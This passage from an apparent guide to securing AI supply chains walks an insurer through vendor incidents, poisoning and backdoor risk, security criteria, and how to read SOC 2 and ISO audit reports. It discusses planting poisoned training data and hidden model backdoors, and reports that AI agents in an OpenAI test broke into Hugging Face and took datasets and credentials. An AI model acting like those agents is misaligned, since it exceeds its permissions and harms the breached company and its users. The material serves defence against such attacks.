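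Hugging Face published its notice within the week, before it knew whether the intruders had reached customers' or partners' data. It reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Tampering would matter more than the theft to anyone who downloads from the site, since one altered popular model could reach thousands of customers. The finding was early, but organisations that keep their own checksums of downloaded models can verify it.

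The case also shows that intruders don't always have human motives. The insurer's list of people who might gain from a wrong answer would not have included an AI system that another company was testing.

Business Insider reported in June 2025 that Scale AI had kept project documents for customers including Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. The documents included instructions that the customers regarded as confidential, as well as contractors' names and private email addresses. Scale said it was investigating and had stopped staff from sharing documents publicly.

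Anyone could also edit some of the documents. An outsider who changed a labelling guide could have altered the work of every annotator who followed it. Business Insider reported no such change. A customer can easily guard against such tampering by keeping its own copy of the instructions and periodically comparing it with the one annotators see.

### The intern at ByteDance

The clearest reported case of sabotage involved an insider at a developer, not a vendor. In October 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, confirmed that in August it had dismissed an intern on its commercial technology team for maliciously interfering with AI model training in one of the team's research projects.

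Posts on Chinese social media claimed that the sabotage affected more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called those claims seriously exaggerated and said its commercial projects and large language models were unaffected. In November 2024, Chinese media reported that the company had sued the former intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), accusing him of tampering with code.

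The two accounts of the damage differ greatly, and both sides had something to gain. A company has good reason to play down sabotage of its models, and anyone can write an anonymous post. The lawsuit indicates how large a loss ByteDance was prepared to argue for, but its claim is not a court's finding.

An intern is junior but may need the same access to shared training code as permanent staff. In the insurer's map, the intern would appear in the row for the training job, among the provider's engineers. The intern reportedly aimed to make training go wrong, which is easier to notice than a hidden backdoor.

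### Has a vendor planted a backdoor?

The table lists the cases in order of date.

| Case | Way in | What someone read or copied | What someone changed | How long notice took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 2024 | An intern's access to training | Not the issue | Training of a research model | Public statement about two months after the dismissal |
| Scale AI, 2025 | Documents open to anyone with the link | Customers' instructions, contractors' details | No change reported | The press published first |
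| Mercor, March 2026 | Malicious LiteLLM release | Extent unconfirmed | The LiteLLM package | Disclosed on 31 March, the month of the attack |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | AI agents from an OpenAI test | Internal datasets, credentials | No evidence of changes to public models | Within a week of detection |
| Fireworks, 6 October 2026 | Stolen internal credentials | Secrets, billing data, datasets, incomplete weights | No change reported | First customers told in one to three days; datasets and weights after a month |
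| Uber, 7 October 2026 | The vendor's valid credentials | Licence data of 149,346 people | No change reported | Uber told in two days, drivers after a month |
| LiteLLM, 21 October 2026 | Three engineers' accounts | Credentials on users' machines | The LiteLLM package | Release withdrawn within three hours |
| Fireworks, 24 October 2026 | A cloud company that hosted its machines | More customer data | An unauthorised job ran | Wider notice on 9 November |
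| Notion, autumn 2026 | Its data at Fireworks | Chat transcripts | No change reported | A week from Fireworks' warning to customers' notices |
| Cursor, October 2026 | A key that it had given to Fireworks | Coding sessions, code, support data | An extension in its marketplace | First notice a day after the extension appeared |

None of these cases shows a vendor planting a backdoor in a model that a customer later used. The closest cases are the altered extension, which was ordinary software, and the ByteDance intern, who worked for the developer and apparently wanted to disrupt the training.

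One explanation is that such backdoors are rare. The criminals in the Fireworks and LiteLLM cases wanted keys, which they could use or sell within days. To profit from a backdoor, an attacker needs the customer to deploy the model, a way to put the trigger in its input, and resulting behaviour that is worth money to someone. A vendor that planted one would also risk its whole business. A large customer stopped work with Mercor even over a breach that Mercor had not caused on purpose.

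The other explanation is that nobody notices them. The incidents in the table were discovered through visible traces, such as an unexpected login, a malicious file or a document that a journalist could open. A dormant backdoor leaves no such trace. Even a customer that saw one strange answer would probably blame an ordinary error and retrain the model without reporting anything.

A small calculation shows how little an empty record can prove. Suppose that vendors have planted *N* backdoors and that each has an independent chance *d* of becoming public. The probability that the public has heard of none is

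*P*(none) = (1 − *d*)^*N*.

If half of all backdoors came to light, there would be only about a 3% chance that five would all stay hidden, so the absence of reported cases would be good evidence that backdoors are rare. If only one in a hundred came to light, there would be a 37% chance of hearing about none even if 100 existed. Nobody has measured the actual share, but the experiments with hidden triggers suggest that it is small for a customer that runs only routine tests.

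Sabotage of ordinary commercial models is still more likely to be rare than to be going unnoticed, because the recorded attackers had easier ways to make money and the vendors had much to lose. This argument is weaker for a model that approves payments or controls access to something valuable, because a hidden behaviour there could be worth more to an attacker than a stolen key. For the insurer, whose claims handlers still read every draft, theft of the old claim files is the better documented danger.

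## Security criteria for vendors

Customers should ask bidders about tampering as well as theft. Theft at AI vendors is better documented, but a customer may never notice a hidden change later. Government agencies and industry groups have published long lists of suitable controls. A customer can condense these into ten criteria, decide what evidence would satisfy each one, and, before any bids arrive, choose which are mandatory.

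### The published guidance

Six documents cover most of the security criteria for vendors. The Australian Cyber Security Centre published its guidance in October 2025 and updated it in March 2026. The guidance gives a key question for each risk, such as "How do you verify that a saved model is not compromised?" The Coalition for Secure AI approved its tables of threats and controls in June 2025. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and three foreign partners. That document focuses on data.

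NIST, the US standards institute, adds AI tasks to its general framework for secure software in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). NIST says the document is for organisations that acquire AI systems as well as those that build them. OWASP covers the development environment in the most detail.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, released version 1.1 of its AI Controls Matrix in 2026. The matrix has 247 control objectives in 18 domains and comes with assessment and audit materials, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). Bregkou's *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (2026) adds that the Alliance has mapped the matrix to the EU AI Act and ISO 42001, which helps customers that must report against either.

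| Publisher | Latest version | What it adds for someone choosing a vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Cyber Security Centre | March 2026 | Key questions for each risk; audit rights; bills of materials for both AI and software |
| Coalition for Secure AI | June 2025 | A data manifest; two-person code review; a list of evidence to request from providers |
| NSA | May 2025 | A signed record of every data change; a certificate that the data contains nothing known to be compromised |
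| NIST | July 2024 | A list of the data whose provenance is unknown |
| OWASP | Undated | Screening of development staff; separate areas for data and training |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 2026 | 247 control objectives with audit materials |

The publishers largely agree on provenance records, narrow access and checksums. They differ more on personnel and on how much a customer should accept without verification. The Australian agency lets each organisation decide which measures to prioritise. A customer with a security team could work through all 247 objectives for a tier 1 vendor, but most data contracts need a shorter list.

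### Ten criteria

The table lists questions, based on the guidance, that a customer can ask a bidder. The last column refers to the steps on the customer's supply-chain map.

| Criterion | Question | Evidence that counts | Weak answer | Entry point it protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance of data | Where did each item come from, and who changed it? | A sample delivery that gives the source, the author's code number and any model used for each item | "We use trusted sources" | Public sources, writing and labelling, model-written text |
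| Vetting | How do you know who is doing the work? | Identity-check records, with names hidden, for workers whom the customer picks | "All our experts are vetted" | Writing and labelling, training job |
| Access and approval | Can one person alone change approved data or start a training job? | A live attempt that the system refuses | "Only authorised staff have access" | Review and filtering, storage, training job |
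| Subcontractors | Who else will handle the work? | A list of firms and freelancers with their tasks, countries and access | "We work with trusted partners" | Every step done outside the vendor |
| Software and build systems | Which package versions ran on a given day? | The dependency list, with checksums, from a recent job | "We scan for vulnerabilities" | Training code, data-cleaning tools |
| Versions and logs | Who can alter or delete a log? | Copies that reach the customer's own storage during the work | "We keep logs for a year" | Storage, training job, delivery |
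| Separation between customers | What can other customers, and staff on their projects, reach? | A penetration-test report and a list of who holds which storage keys | "Each customer's data is separate" | Storage, training job |
| AI bill of materials | What went into this model or dataset? | A signed list from an earlier delivery, with checksums that match the files | A marketing page | Base model, adapter, delivery |
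| Incident history | What went wrong last, and when did customers hear? | A dated incident report and a customer willing to discuss it | "We have never had a breach" | Any step that a stolen login can reach |
| Ownership and conflicts | Who owns you, and who else do you work for? | A list of large owners, board seats and competing customers, checked against public records | "We are independent" | Everything the vendor can read or change |

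### Records of data and changes

A provenance record should let the customer trace a suspicious item back to its source and author. The Coalition for Secure AI proposes a manifest that lists checksums, token counts, each processing step, and the exact version and origin of every source. It proposes the same record for fine-tuning and validation data. Including validation data is sensible because someone who alters it can hide a fault in the model.

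The pairs about one garage make up 37.5% of the dishonest annotator's work, so they would stand out in a report sorted by annotator. The insurer can produce that report only if each pair is labeled with its annotator's identifier. A code number is enough, so the annotation firm does not have to disclose names.

The summary page *NIST SP 800-218A* lists documenting which data have no known provenance as a medium-priority task. The task is simple, though vendors may find it uncomfortable, and a customer buying training data should rank it higher. If a bidder admits that it cannot trace, say, 4% of its items, it has at least checked, and the customer can exclude those items. A bidder that claims to trace everything should be able to show the record for any item the customer picks.

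For changes, NSA recommends a signed, append-only database, which means that staff can add entries but cannot alter or remove old ones. Whoever revises the data also signs the revision. One common way to build such a record is to give each entry a checksum that covers the previous checksum as well:

*c*ᵢ = *H*(entryᵢ, *c*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *H* is the checksum function. If someone changes entry 40, *c*₄₀ changes, and so does every value after it. But a vendor that runs the whole database can change entry 40 and then recompute all the later values. NSA's aim is that no single party can alter data undetected, and a record held only by the vendor does not meet that aim. The customer can detect such changes by having the vendor send it the latest checksum every day, because a rewritten history would no longer match the checksums the customer already has.

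NSA accepts that organisations sometimes need to delete old material. For example, the insurer will eventually want its vendors to delete the claim files. A vendor can delete a file's content but keep its checksum in the record, so the chain stays intact.

### People, permissions and subcontractors

OWASP lists screening development staff as an example of good security. The Cloud Security Alliance's matrix has a domain for human resources, according to Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix*. The Coalition for Secure AI addresses insider risk mainly through access controls, code review and logs. A customer can reasonably ask a fine-tuning provider both to screen its engineers and to apply these controls to their work.

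Annotators are harder to vet because many are freelancers who work from home for a few weeks. An identity check at sign-up may mean little if someone later sells or lends their account, so the customer should ask how the vendor confirms during the job that the same person is still working. A short declaration of interests might have revealed the annotator's brother and his garage, if the insurer had asked everyone writing about car repairs to declare family ties to the trade. A criminal record check would not have. Some people would lie on the declaration, but it also warns them that someone may check for such ties.

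The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that a second person review model code, and warns against systems that let developers bring unreviewed changes into a training run. A customer should extend this rule to approved data, labelling instructions, filter rules and training job settings, since changing any of these can change the model. In the October attack on LiteLLM, one intruder held both the author's and the approver's accounts, so the customer should also ask how approvers log in. A physical security key that the approver must touch makes it much harder for a remote attacker to take over a second account.

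OWASP suggests keeping incoming data, data preparation and training in separate areas, each open only to the people who need it. Testing data before it enters the training area can then catch poisoning that happened at the supplier or during preparation. Without this separation, an engineer who prepares the data could alter it after the tests.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre wants direct and third-party suppliers to report incidents as soon as they discover them, and customers to know whether their data goes abroad. A bidder that can't list its subcontractors can't promise that they will report incidents promptly, or tell the customer whether data goes abroad. The list should include cloud companies, since intruders reached Fireworks' development machines through one. It should also include freelancers, at least by number and country, because a data vendor may not think of them as subcontractors.

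### Software and shared systems

A training job can use hundreds of packages, many of which are installed only because another package depends on them. The Coalition for Secure AI considers it unrealistic for machine-learning engineers to track them all by hand. It recommends fixing every package to a specific version, verifying its checksum and recording the full list for each training run. It also refers to SLSA, a set of levels for how well a build process resists tampering.

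A buyer can test a vendor's records by asking about a recent incident, specifically whether any machine that handles training data installed LiteLLM version 1.107.0 on 21 October 2026. A vendor with proper records can answer within minutes and show how it knows. A vendor that waits a day or two before installing new versions would have avoided that release. Waiting also delays security fixes, so the vendor needs a faster route for urgent ones.

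Fine-tuning providers usually serve many customers on the same machines. The Coalition advises customers to find out how a provider isolates them from one another and to ask for penetration-test reports, in which hired testers describe their attempts to break in. OWASP adds confidential computing, a hardware feature that can hide data and weights from the provider's own engineers even during training. That would protect the insurer's claim files from a curious employee, but it would not make the training data more trustworthy.

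How well a data vendor keeps its customers' information separate depends partly on how it assigns annotators. An annotator who works for two rival laboratories in the same month has read both sets of instructions, however carefully the vendor separates the files. A customer whose instructions are confidential can ask for annotators who have no competing assignment, though it will probably have to pay more.

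The Coalition lists five kinds of evidence to request from a fine-tuning provider: cryptographic proof that the machines run the declared configuration, dependency scan reports, access logs, signed records of the model at each stage, and an outside assessment. A SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate may provide part of the outside assessment. The signed records are the most useful against tampering with a partly trained model, because the provider can check each saved copy before resuming training from it.

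### The AI bill of materials

An AI bill of materials is a structured list of the models, datasets and software used to build an AI system. It extends the software bill of materials, or SBOM, which many software companies already produce. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum contents for such a list, which it calls an SBOM for AI. Security agencies from all seven countries issued the document in collaboration with the European Commission.

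The G7 list has seven parts, which cover the list itself, the whole system, the models, the datasets, the infrastructure, the security properties and the performance measures. A customer can benefit from the list without filling in every field. The table shows how the insurer's fine-tuning provider might complete some of the G7 elements.

| G7 element | Entry for the insurer's adapter | What the insurer can do with it |
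|---|---|---|
| Model producer | The base model's developer and the fine-tuning provider | See who could have changed the weights |
| Model description | An adapter for claims letters; base model and version; any model used to write training data; known weaknesses | Check whether the model that wrote the data belongs to the same family as the base model |
| Model hash value | A checksum for each delivered file | Confirm that the files arrived unchanged |
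| Dependency relationship | Training code and the packages it includes | Search for a package after someone reports it as malicious |
| Generation context | "After training" | Tell a record of the finished product from a plan |
| Author and signature | The fine-tuning provider's name and digital signature | Know who vouches for the list |

The G7 group expects the description field to name the model on which fine-tuning began. That would have told Composer 2's users what they had to work out from an internal identifier. The field can also name a model whose answers were used as training data, which the customer needs to know to rule out subliminal learning.

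The signature shows who signed the list and that nobody has altered it since, but the signer may have lied or not known the truth. The organisation that writes the list may not have made the component, so a fine-tuning provider may simply copy what the base model's developer claims. The G7 group tells authors to mark a version as unknown if the producer has not stated it. A customer should welcome such entries and be more suspicious of a long list that has none. A bill of materials cannot reveal a backdoor in the weights of a correctly named model.

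The G7 elements are voluntary, and ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, expects them to change as the technology does (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026). They add to the ordinary software list, which CISA and agencies from many other countries updated in July 2026 (CISA, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*). The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) notes that the elements in the updated list apply to all software and that AI systems may need more. The customer should therefore request both lists and name the edition of each.

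A customer who wants these documents as part of the delivery can consult P-SSCRM's *SSDF-AI NIST Secure Software Development Practices for Gen AI version 1.1 (SSDF-AI)*. This page, part of a framework for software supply-chain risk, links NIST's data tasks to contract terms and another NIST task to the delivery of provenance records and an SBOM.

### Incidents, owners and other customers

The Coalition for Secure AI suggests judging the people who maintain a software package by how quickly they respond to reported faults and how openly they communicate. The same test works for vendors. A count of past incidents is less useful, because large vendors attract more attacks and careless ones may not detect breaches. A vendor that says it has never had a breach should be able to explain how it would detect one.

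Dates are also informative. Fireworks, for example, took a month to report that datasets were involved. A customer considering Fireworks today could ask what evidence supported its first statement and what has changed in its investigation process since then. A vendor that answers such questions precisely may be a better choice than one with no history to examine.

A vendor's ownership can indicate its motives, which the other criteria hardly cover. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists ownership among the main considerations and notes that control can change over time. Scale AI's customers faced such a change when Meta bought nearly half of the company. The insurer should check whether a rival insurer or a chain of repair garages owns the vendor. It should also ask for notice of any large change in ownership, early enough to withdraw its claim files.

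A vendor that sells both the training pairs and the test for them also has a conflict of interest. The insurer can avoid this by having another firm write the test.

### Protection against poisoning and theft

Encryption mainly prevents disclosure, so it is an incomplete answer to questions about tampering, though vendors often give it. Of the NSA's ten general practices for data security, four mainly prevent disclosure: encrypting data, storing it on certified devices, masking personal details and erasing old drives. Provenance tracking, checksums and signed revisions are aimed at tampering. Access controls, trusted computing environments and regular risk assessments help with both.

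A bidder could follow all four disclosure practices and still deliver the annotator's poisoned pairs to the insurer in encrypted form.

The ten criteria in the earlier table also divide into those that address theft, tampering or both. Separation between customers mainly prevents theft, but it also matters for tampering if one customer's keys allow it to write to another's storage. Provenance records and the AI bill of materials mainly help with tampering. Vetting, subcontractor lists and software controls matter for both.

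Access rules and logs are easy to misread because they can cover reading, writing or both. A rule that two people must approve each change does not stop one of them from copying the file, and a log of changes will not show the copying. The customer should therefore ask who can read the data, who can write to it, and whether the vendor logs both kinds of access.

### Asking for proof

Security staff often complain that vendor questionnaires collect promises. The sample questionnaire in *Revamping Third Party Vendor Assessments for the Age of Large Language Models* (Schwenger, 2024) illustrates the problem. Many of its questions ask for a yes or no, such as whether the vendor has "robust data privacy policies and controls in place", and others ask the vendor to describe its measures. An honest vendor would tick yes, but so would a dishonest one, or one that believes its controls work but has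 never tested them. The questionnaire also asks for documents in several places, and those requests are its most useful part.

NSA advises customers to consider requiring certification that data is free from known compromised material. A vendor that has never searched for poisoned data can truthfully sign that certification because it knows of none, so the customer should also ask what the vendor searched for and how. OWASP acknowledges that supply-chain controls rely on accurate and complete records, and that false provenance claims limit what the controls can achieve.

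A customer can get beyond promises by choosing the sample itself. Suppose that a bidder says a second person approved every change to its data last year. The customer picks 20 changes at random and asks to see the approvals. If a share *f* of all changes had no approval, the chance of finding at least one of them is about

1 − (1 − *f*)²⁰.

If the vendor skipped approval for 10% of its changes, this check would reveal it 88% of the time. If it skipped approval for only 1%, the chance falls to 18%. Sampling is therefore useful for detecting frequent lapses but unlikely to catch a single malicious change.

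Live demonstrations are harder to fake than documents. During a video call, the customer can ask one of the vendor's engineers to try to change an approved file without a second person's approval, or to delete a log entry. The test takes a few minutes, and a small, careful firm can do as well on it as a large one with dedicated policy staff. A vendor could still prepare a special system for the call, so the customer should repeat the test on its own project once work begins.

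Forged records are also easier to catch when the customer can check them against something it already has. For example, the checksum recorded for an earlier delivery must match the file on the customer's own disk. If a bidder has no earlier delivery, a small paid trial can provide one.

These methods suggest a scoring scale based on evidence, from 0 to 5:

- 0: the bidder cannot or will not meet the criterion
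- 1: it states that it does
- 2: it has a written policy
- 3: it shows records from real work
- 4: it shows records that the customer picked or checked independently
- 5: the customer or an outside tester tried to defeat the control and failed

On this scale, a questionnaire full of confident answers earns an average of 1.

### Two bidders for the insurer's contract

Suppose two data vendors bid to supply the insurer's 100,000 question-and-answer pairs. Both would subcontract to an annotation firm. Bidder A is a large company with a polished security programme. Its annotation firm removes all author identifiers before delivery, and Bidder A says it cannot change this. Bidder B is smaller and has less documentation, but every pair in its trial delivery carries a code number for the person who wrote it.

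The insurer gives each criterion a weight and calculates the weighted average of each bidder's scores. It has decided in advance that a bidder needs an average of at least 3.

| Criterion | Weight | Bidder A | Bidder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance of data | 15% | 0 | 4 |
| Vetting | 10% | 4 | 3 |
| Access and approval | 15% | 5 | 3 |
| Subcontractors | 10% | 4 | 4 |
| Software and build systems | 10% | 5 | 3 |
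| Versions and logs | 10% | 4 | 3 |
| Separation between customers | 10% | 5 | 3 |
| AI bill of materials | 5% | 5 | 2 |
| Incident history | 10% | 4 | 3 |
| Ownership and conflicts | 5% | 4 | 4 |
| Weighted average | 100% | 3.80 | 3.25 |

Bidder A passes comfortably and wins, although the insurer could not trace a bad training pair to its author. Bidder A's strong scores for software and separation do not make up for this, because those criteria cover other steps.

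Changing the weights is an awkward remedy. If the other weights kept their proportions, the insurer would have to give provenance more than 25% before Bidder B came out ahead, and about 33% before Bidder A fell below the pass mark. An even stronger bidder could survive a higher weight. With a weight *w* on the failed criterion and full marks for everything else, a bidder scores

5 × (1 − *w*),

which stays at or above 3 until *w* exceeds 40%. Since the weights must add up to 100%, only two criteria can ever have that much. An insurer with three or more indispensable criteria cannot protect them all through weights.

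The insurer can solve this problem by setting a minimum score for each criterion it considers essential and removing any bidder that falls short before it calculates an average. For this contract, it might require a score of at least 3 on each of four criteria: provenance, access and approval, subcontractors, and versions and logs. Bidder A falls short on provenance, while Bidder B meets all four minimums. The insurer then uses the average only to choose among the remaining bidders.

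The list of minimums should be short, or no bidder will pass it. A criterion belongs on the list if failing it would leave an entry point with no other adequate check. The insurer can manage without a complete bill of materials for a set of question-and-answer pairs, but it can't work out afterwards who wrote them. The fine-tuning provider, in tier 1, would have different minimums: two-person approval of training jobs, fixed software versions, job logs that reach the insurer during the run, and a signed bill of materials that names the base model.

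The insurer need not rule out a bidder that fails a minimum. It could reconsider Bidder A if the bidder persuades its annotation firm to leave the code numbers in and supplies 500 new pairs as proof. If neither bidder can meet all four minimums, having the insurer's own claims staff write a smaller set would be safer than dropping a requirement in order to award the contract.

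## What certificates and audit reports show

When the insurer asks bidders for evidence, many will send a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate. These documents show that an outside assessor has examined the vendor's controls, which can save the insurer weeks of work. But the vendor chooses and pays the assessor, and usually decides which of its systems the assessment covers.

### The main schemes

Accountants in the United States have issued System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports since 2011 under standards from their professional body, the AICPA. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* explains that SOC 1 reports deal with controls that affect customers' financial reporting. SOC 2 reports must cover security and can also cover availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A customer worried about tampering should check whether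 the report covers processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately.

A Type I report gives the auditor's opinion on whether the vendor had suitable controls in place on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. Type II is much stronger evidence, because a vendor can put controls in place just for a single day.

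Vendors may share a SOC 2 report only with readers who know enough about the system to understand it, so customers normally have to ask for it. A "SOC 2 compliant" badge on a website is no substitute for the report. According to the Journal of Accountancy, accountants never use the word "compliance" in these examinations.

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is one for managing AI. For both, a certification body checks whether the organisation has assessed its risks, chosen controls and followed its own procedures. The certificate itself is short, so the customer should also ask for the statement of applicability, in which the vendor lists the controls it has adopted and explains any it has left out.

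The Cloud Security Alliance runs STAR for AI, an assurance scheme built on its AI Controls Matrix. At the entry level, the vendor answers a questionnaire about its own controls and the Alliance publishes the answers. A higher level adds outside certification to ISO/IEC 42001. Customers should check which level a vendor has, because a self-assessment is no more independent than any other questionnaire the vendor fills in.

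| Scheme | Who assesses | Against what | Period | What the customer receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | Licensed accounting firm | AICPA criteria, design of controls only | One date | A full report, on request |
| SOC 2 Type II | Licensed accounting firm | AICPA criteria, design and operation | Usually 3 to 12 months | A full report with tests and results, on request |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Certification body | Requirements for managing information security | Three years, with yearly checks | A certificate; often the statement of applicability |
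| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certification body | Requirements for managing AI | Three years, with yearly checks | A certificate; often the statement of applicability |
| STAR for AI | The vendor at entry level, with outside certification above it | AI Controls Matrix | Depends on the level | An entry in a public registry |

The SOC 2 criteria date from 2017. *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* (Colby, 2023) explains that a 2022 revision added and changed "points of focus", which help readers apply the criteria, but did not change the criteria. Secureframe, which sells compliance software, describes a proposal to cut the number of criteria from 61 to 50 for engagements that begin on or after 31 December 2027. Until then, the insurer's bidders will send reports that use the current criteria.

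### Reading a SOC 2 report

Suppose the insurer's fine-tuning provider sends a Type II report with an unqualified opinion, which means that the auditor found nothing serious enough to change its conclusion. The insurer should begin with the description of the system, because the opinion applies only to what the vendor describes. AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2023) allow an examination to cover a whole organisation, a subsidiary or a single division.

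The following extract is invented, but a real report could say much the same at greater length:

> The system consists of the customer portal and the servers that run finished models. Our examination covers 1 January to 30 June 2026. The company rents its training cluster from a cloud provider. The description excludes that provider's controls, and we did not test them. Customers must restrict and replace the storage keys they give the company. In our opinion, the controls operated effectively throughout the period in all material respects. We noted no exceptions.

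Every sentence could be true even though the auditor never examined the cluster where the fine-tuning provider trains the insurer's adapter. The opening sentence leaves out the fine-tuning provider's controls over training, such as who may start a job or change its settings. The sentence about the cloud provider leaves out that company's controls, such as who can log in to the machines. The insurer would need evidence about both sets of controls, because a separate report from the cloud company would not show who at the fine-tuning provider can alter a job.

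The data vendor's report could have the same weakness. It might cover the website where customers upload files but not the annotation platform, or leave out the annotation firm whose staff write all 100,000 pairs.

Auditors call it the carve-out method when a report leaves out a subcontractor, and Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* describes this as the standard approach. In the rarer inclusive method, the auditor also tests the subcontractor, which has to cooperate and give access. With a carve-out, the customer has to obtain the subcontractor's own report. The vendor's description must still state what the subcontractor does and what types of controls the vendor expects it to have, as Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports* explains. The second intrusion at Fireworks is a good reason to read the subcontractor's report,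 and the insurer can use that passage as a checklist.

The description should also contain the vendor's main promises to its customers and certain past incidents. The AICPA has required both for periods ending after 15 December 2018, according to Plante Moran's *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports* (2019). The auditor judges the controls by whether they help the vendor keep its promises. If the fine-tuning provider promises only that its service will be available and its customers' data confidential, the auditor has little reason to check whether anyone could alter an adapter.

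The invented report ends on 30 June, so if the insurer signs the contract in December, five months have passed without any testing. A vendor can fill the gap with a bridge letter stating that nothing important has changed, but the vendor writes that letter itself. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* suggests asking about new infrastructure, new suppliers and changes in the security team since the report.

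#### Tests and exceptions

The longest part of a Type II report normally lists each control, how the auditor tested it and the result. An entry such as "inspected the approvals for 25 changes" describes real checking, but "asked the engineering manager" means the auditor may have relied on the manager's word. The Journal of Accountancy warns that rushed or heavily automated examinations may depend too much on this kind of questioning.

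An exception is a case where a control did not work as described. OpenExamPrep's *17.4 Service Organization Exceptions and User Controls* (2026) advises readers to weigh an exception's nature, cause, frequency and severity, and not to treat management's reply as proof that the problem was fixed.

Suppose the auditor sampled 25 annotators who had left the data vendor and found that two could still log in a month later. That is 8% of the sample, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 26%. If 3,000 annotators left during the year, between 30 and 780 may have kept their access. The insurer should ask what those accounts could do and whether anyone used them. It can't learn either from an unqualified opinion, since an auditor can report exceptions and still conclude that the controls worked overall.

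An auditor's sample, like the insurer's, will probably miss a single fraudulent approval, so a report with no exceptions is weaker evidence than it seems. Mondaq adds that a record of zero incidents across dozens or hundreds of organisations should prompt questions.

Finally, the report lists controls that the customer must operate. In the invented extract, the customer has to restrict and replace its storage keys. If nobody at the insurer does this, a thief could read the claim files even if all the vendor's controls work perfectly. The insurer should assign each of these tasks to a named person before it sends any data.

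### What the schemes require against tampering

None of these schemes requires an assessor to search a customer's dataset for poisoned examples or test the returned model for a backdoor. Assessors examine how the vendor works, including some controls that would make tampering harder.

| Scheme | Poisoned data | Altered training job | Backdoor in a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Approval of changes to data; accuracy of inputs, if the report covers processing integrity | Approval of changes, if training is in scope | Nothing specific |
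| ISO/IEC 27001 | General controls on access and suppliers | General controls on changes | Nothing specific |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Processes for recording the origin of data and checking its quality | Documented development and testing | Nothing specific |
| STAR for AI | A control on preventing and detecting poisoned data | Controls on the training process | Controls on model integrity and hostile inputs |

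The closest SOC 2 criterion, CC8.1, requires an organisation to authorise, test and approve changes to its infrastructure, data, software and procedures. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* summarises a 2022 point of focus as making sure that "no one can approve or test their own work". If a fine-tuning provider's training system is in scope, that could stop an engineer from changing a training job alone. But points of focus are guidance, and the vendor chooses its own controls, so the insurer should look for the actual control in the report.

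ISO/IEC 42001 deals more directly with training data. Its controls include a documented process for recording where data came from. The standard doesn't specify how detailed the records must be, so a vendor could satisfy this control by recording only that each pair came from the annotation firm. That would not help the insurer find the annotator whose brother owns a garage. A vendor may also leave out a control if it can justify the decision.

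The Cloud Security Alliance's matrix is the only one of these frameworks with a separate control for data poisoning. ISO/IEC 42001 lists poisoning in its guidance on monitoring, as one of several security threats specific to AI. A vendor can meet the Alliance's control by having a sensible detection process. The assessor has to confirm that the process exists and that the vendor uses it, but not that it would catch 300 pairs about one garage.

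A dishonest annotator could work at a well-run, fully certified vendor without breaking any access rule. Certificates are more useful for judging the risk from an intruder with a stolen login, because the intruder has to get past controls that auditors test.

Certificates and audit reports are least informative when the vendor is dishonest, because its managers choose the scope, give the auditor the list of changes to sample, and can leave a job off that list. On the insurer's 0-to-5 scale, a good Type II report deserves a 3 for the controls it covers, or a 4 if the auditor checked the records against an independent source.

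### The Delve affair

An audit report is only as reliable as the examination behind it. In March 2026 an anonymous writer alleged in the article *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) that Delve, an American start-up whose software helps companies prepare for audits, produced false evidence and wrote auditors' conclusions for audit firms that simply signed them. The article also claimed that Delve's "US-based auditors" were really Indian firms operating through American shell companies.

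DeepDelver is the pseudonym of a former Delve client, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). The founders, Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, denied the accusations in a video on 3 April. They called the posts "a coordinated smear campaign" and said the writer had mixed invented claims with selected screenshots. Y Combinator, the investor and training programme that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. Kocalar described this as "parting ways".

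Delve says that it does not fake evidence or sign audit reports, and that independent, licensed firms issue the reports. This answers only part of the accusation, because the auditors' independence would mean little if they merely signed conclusions that Delve's software had written. Delve's help with the paperwork would be ordinary if the auditors examined the evidence and reached their own conclusions.

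According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, DeepDelver also pointed to reports that looked alike, and Delve attributes the similarity to standard industry templates. Two honest companies can use the same wording for a password policy, but identical risk assessments and sample sizes would be harder to explain because they should depend on the company. The allegations remain unproven.

Delve then offered its customers a free new audit, a free penetration test and letters from their auditors. It described the replacement auditors as "AICPA-accredited", which is similar to "AICPA-approved", a phrase that Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* gives as an example of a misstated credential. The same article warns that an auditor who gets many clients through one software company may come under pressure to please it, so a customer that doubts its first report would do better to find the next auditor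 itself.

Several customers left Delve. Wispr Flow, which makes dictation software, switched to Delve's competitor Drata and hired the audit firm A-LIGN. Wispr Flow's *Our path to a new, independent audit* says the company compared several audit firms and their methods before signing.

#### LiteLLM and Mercor

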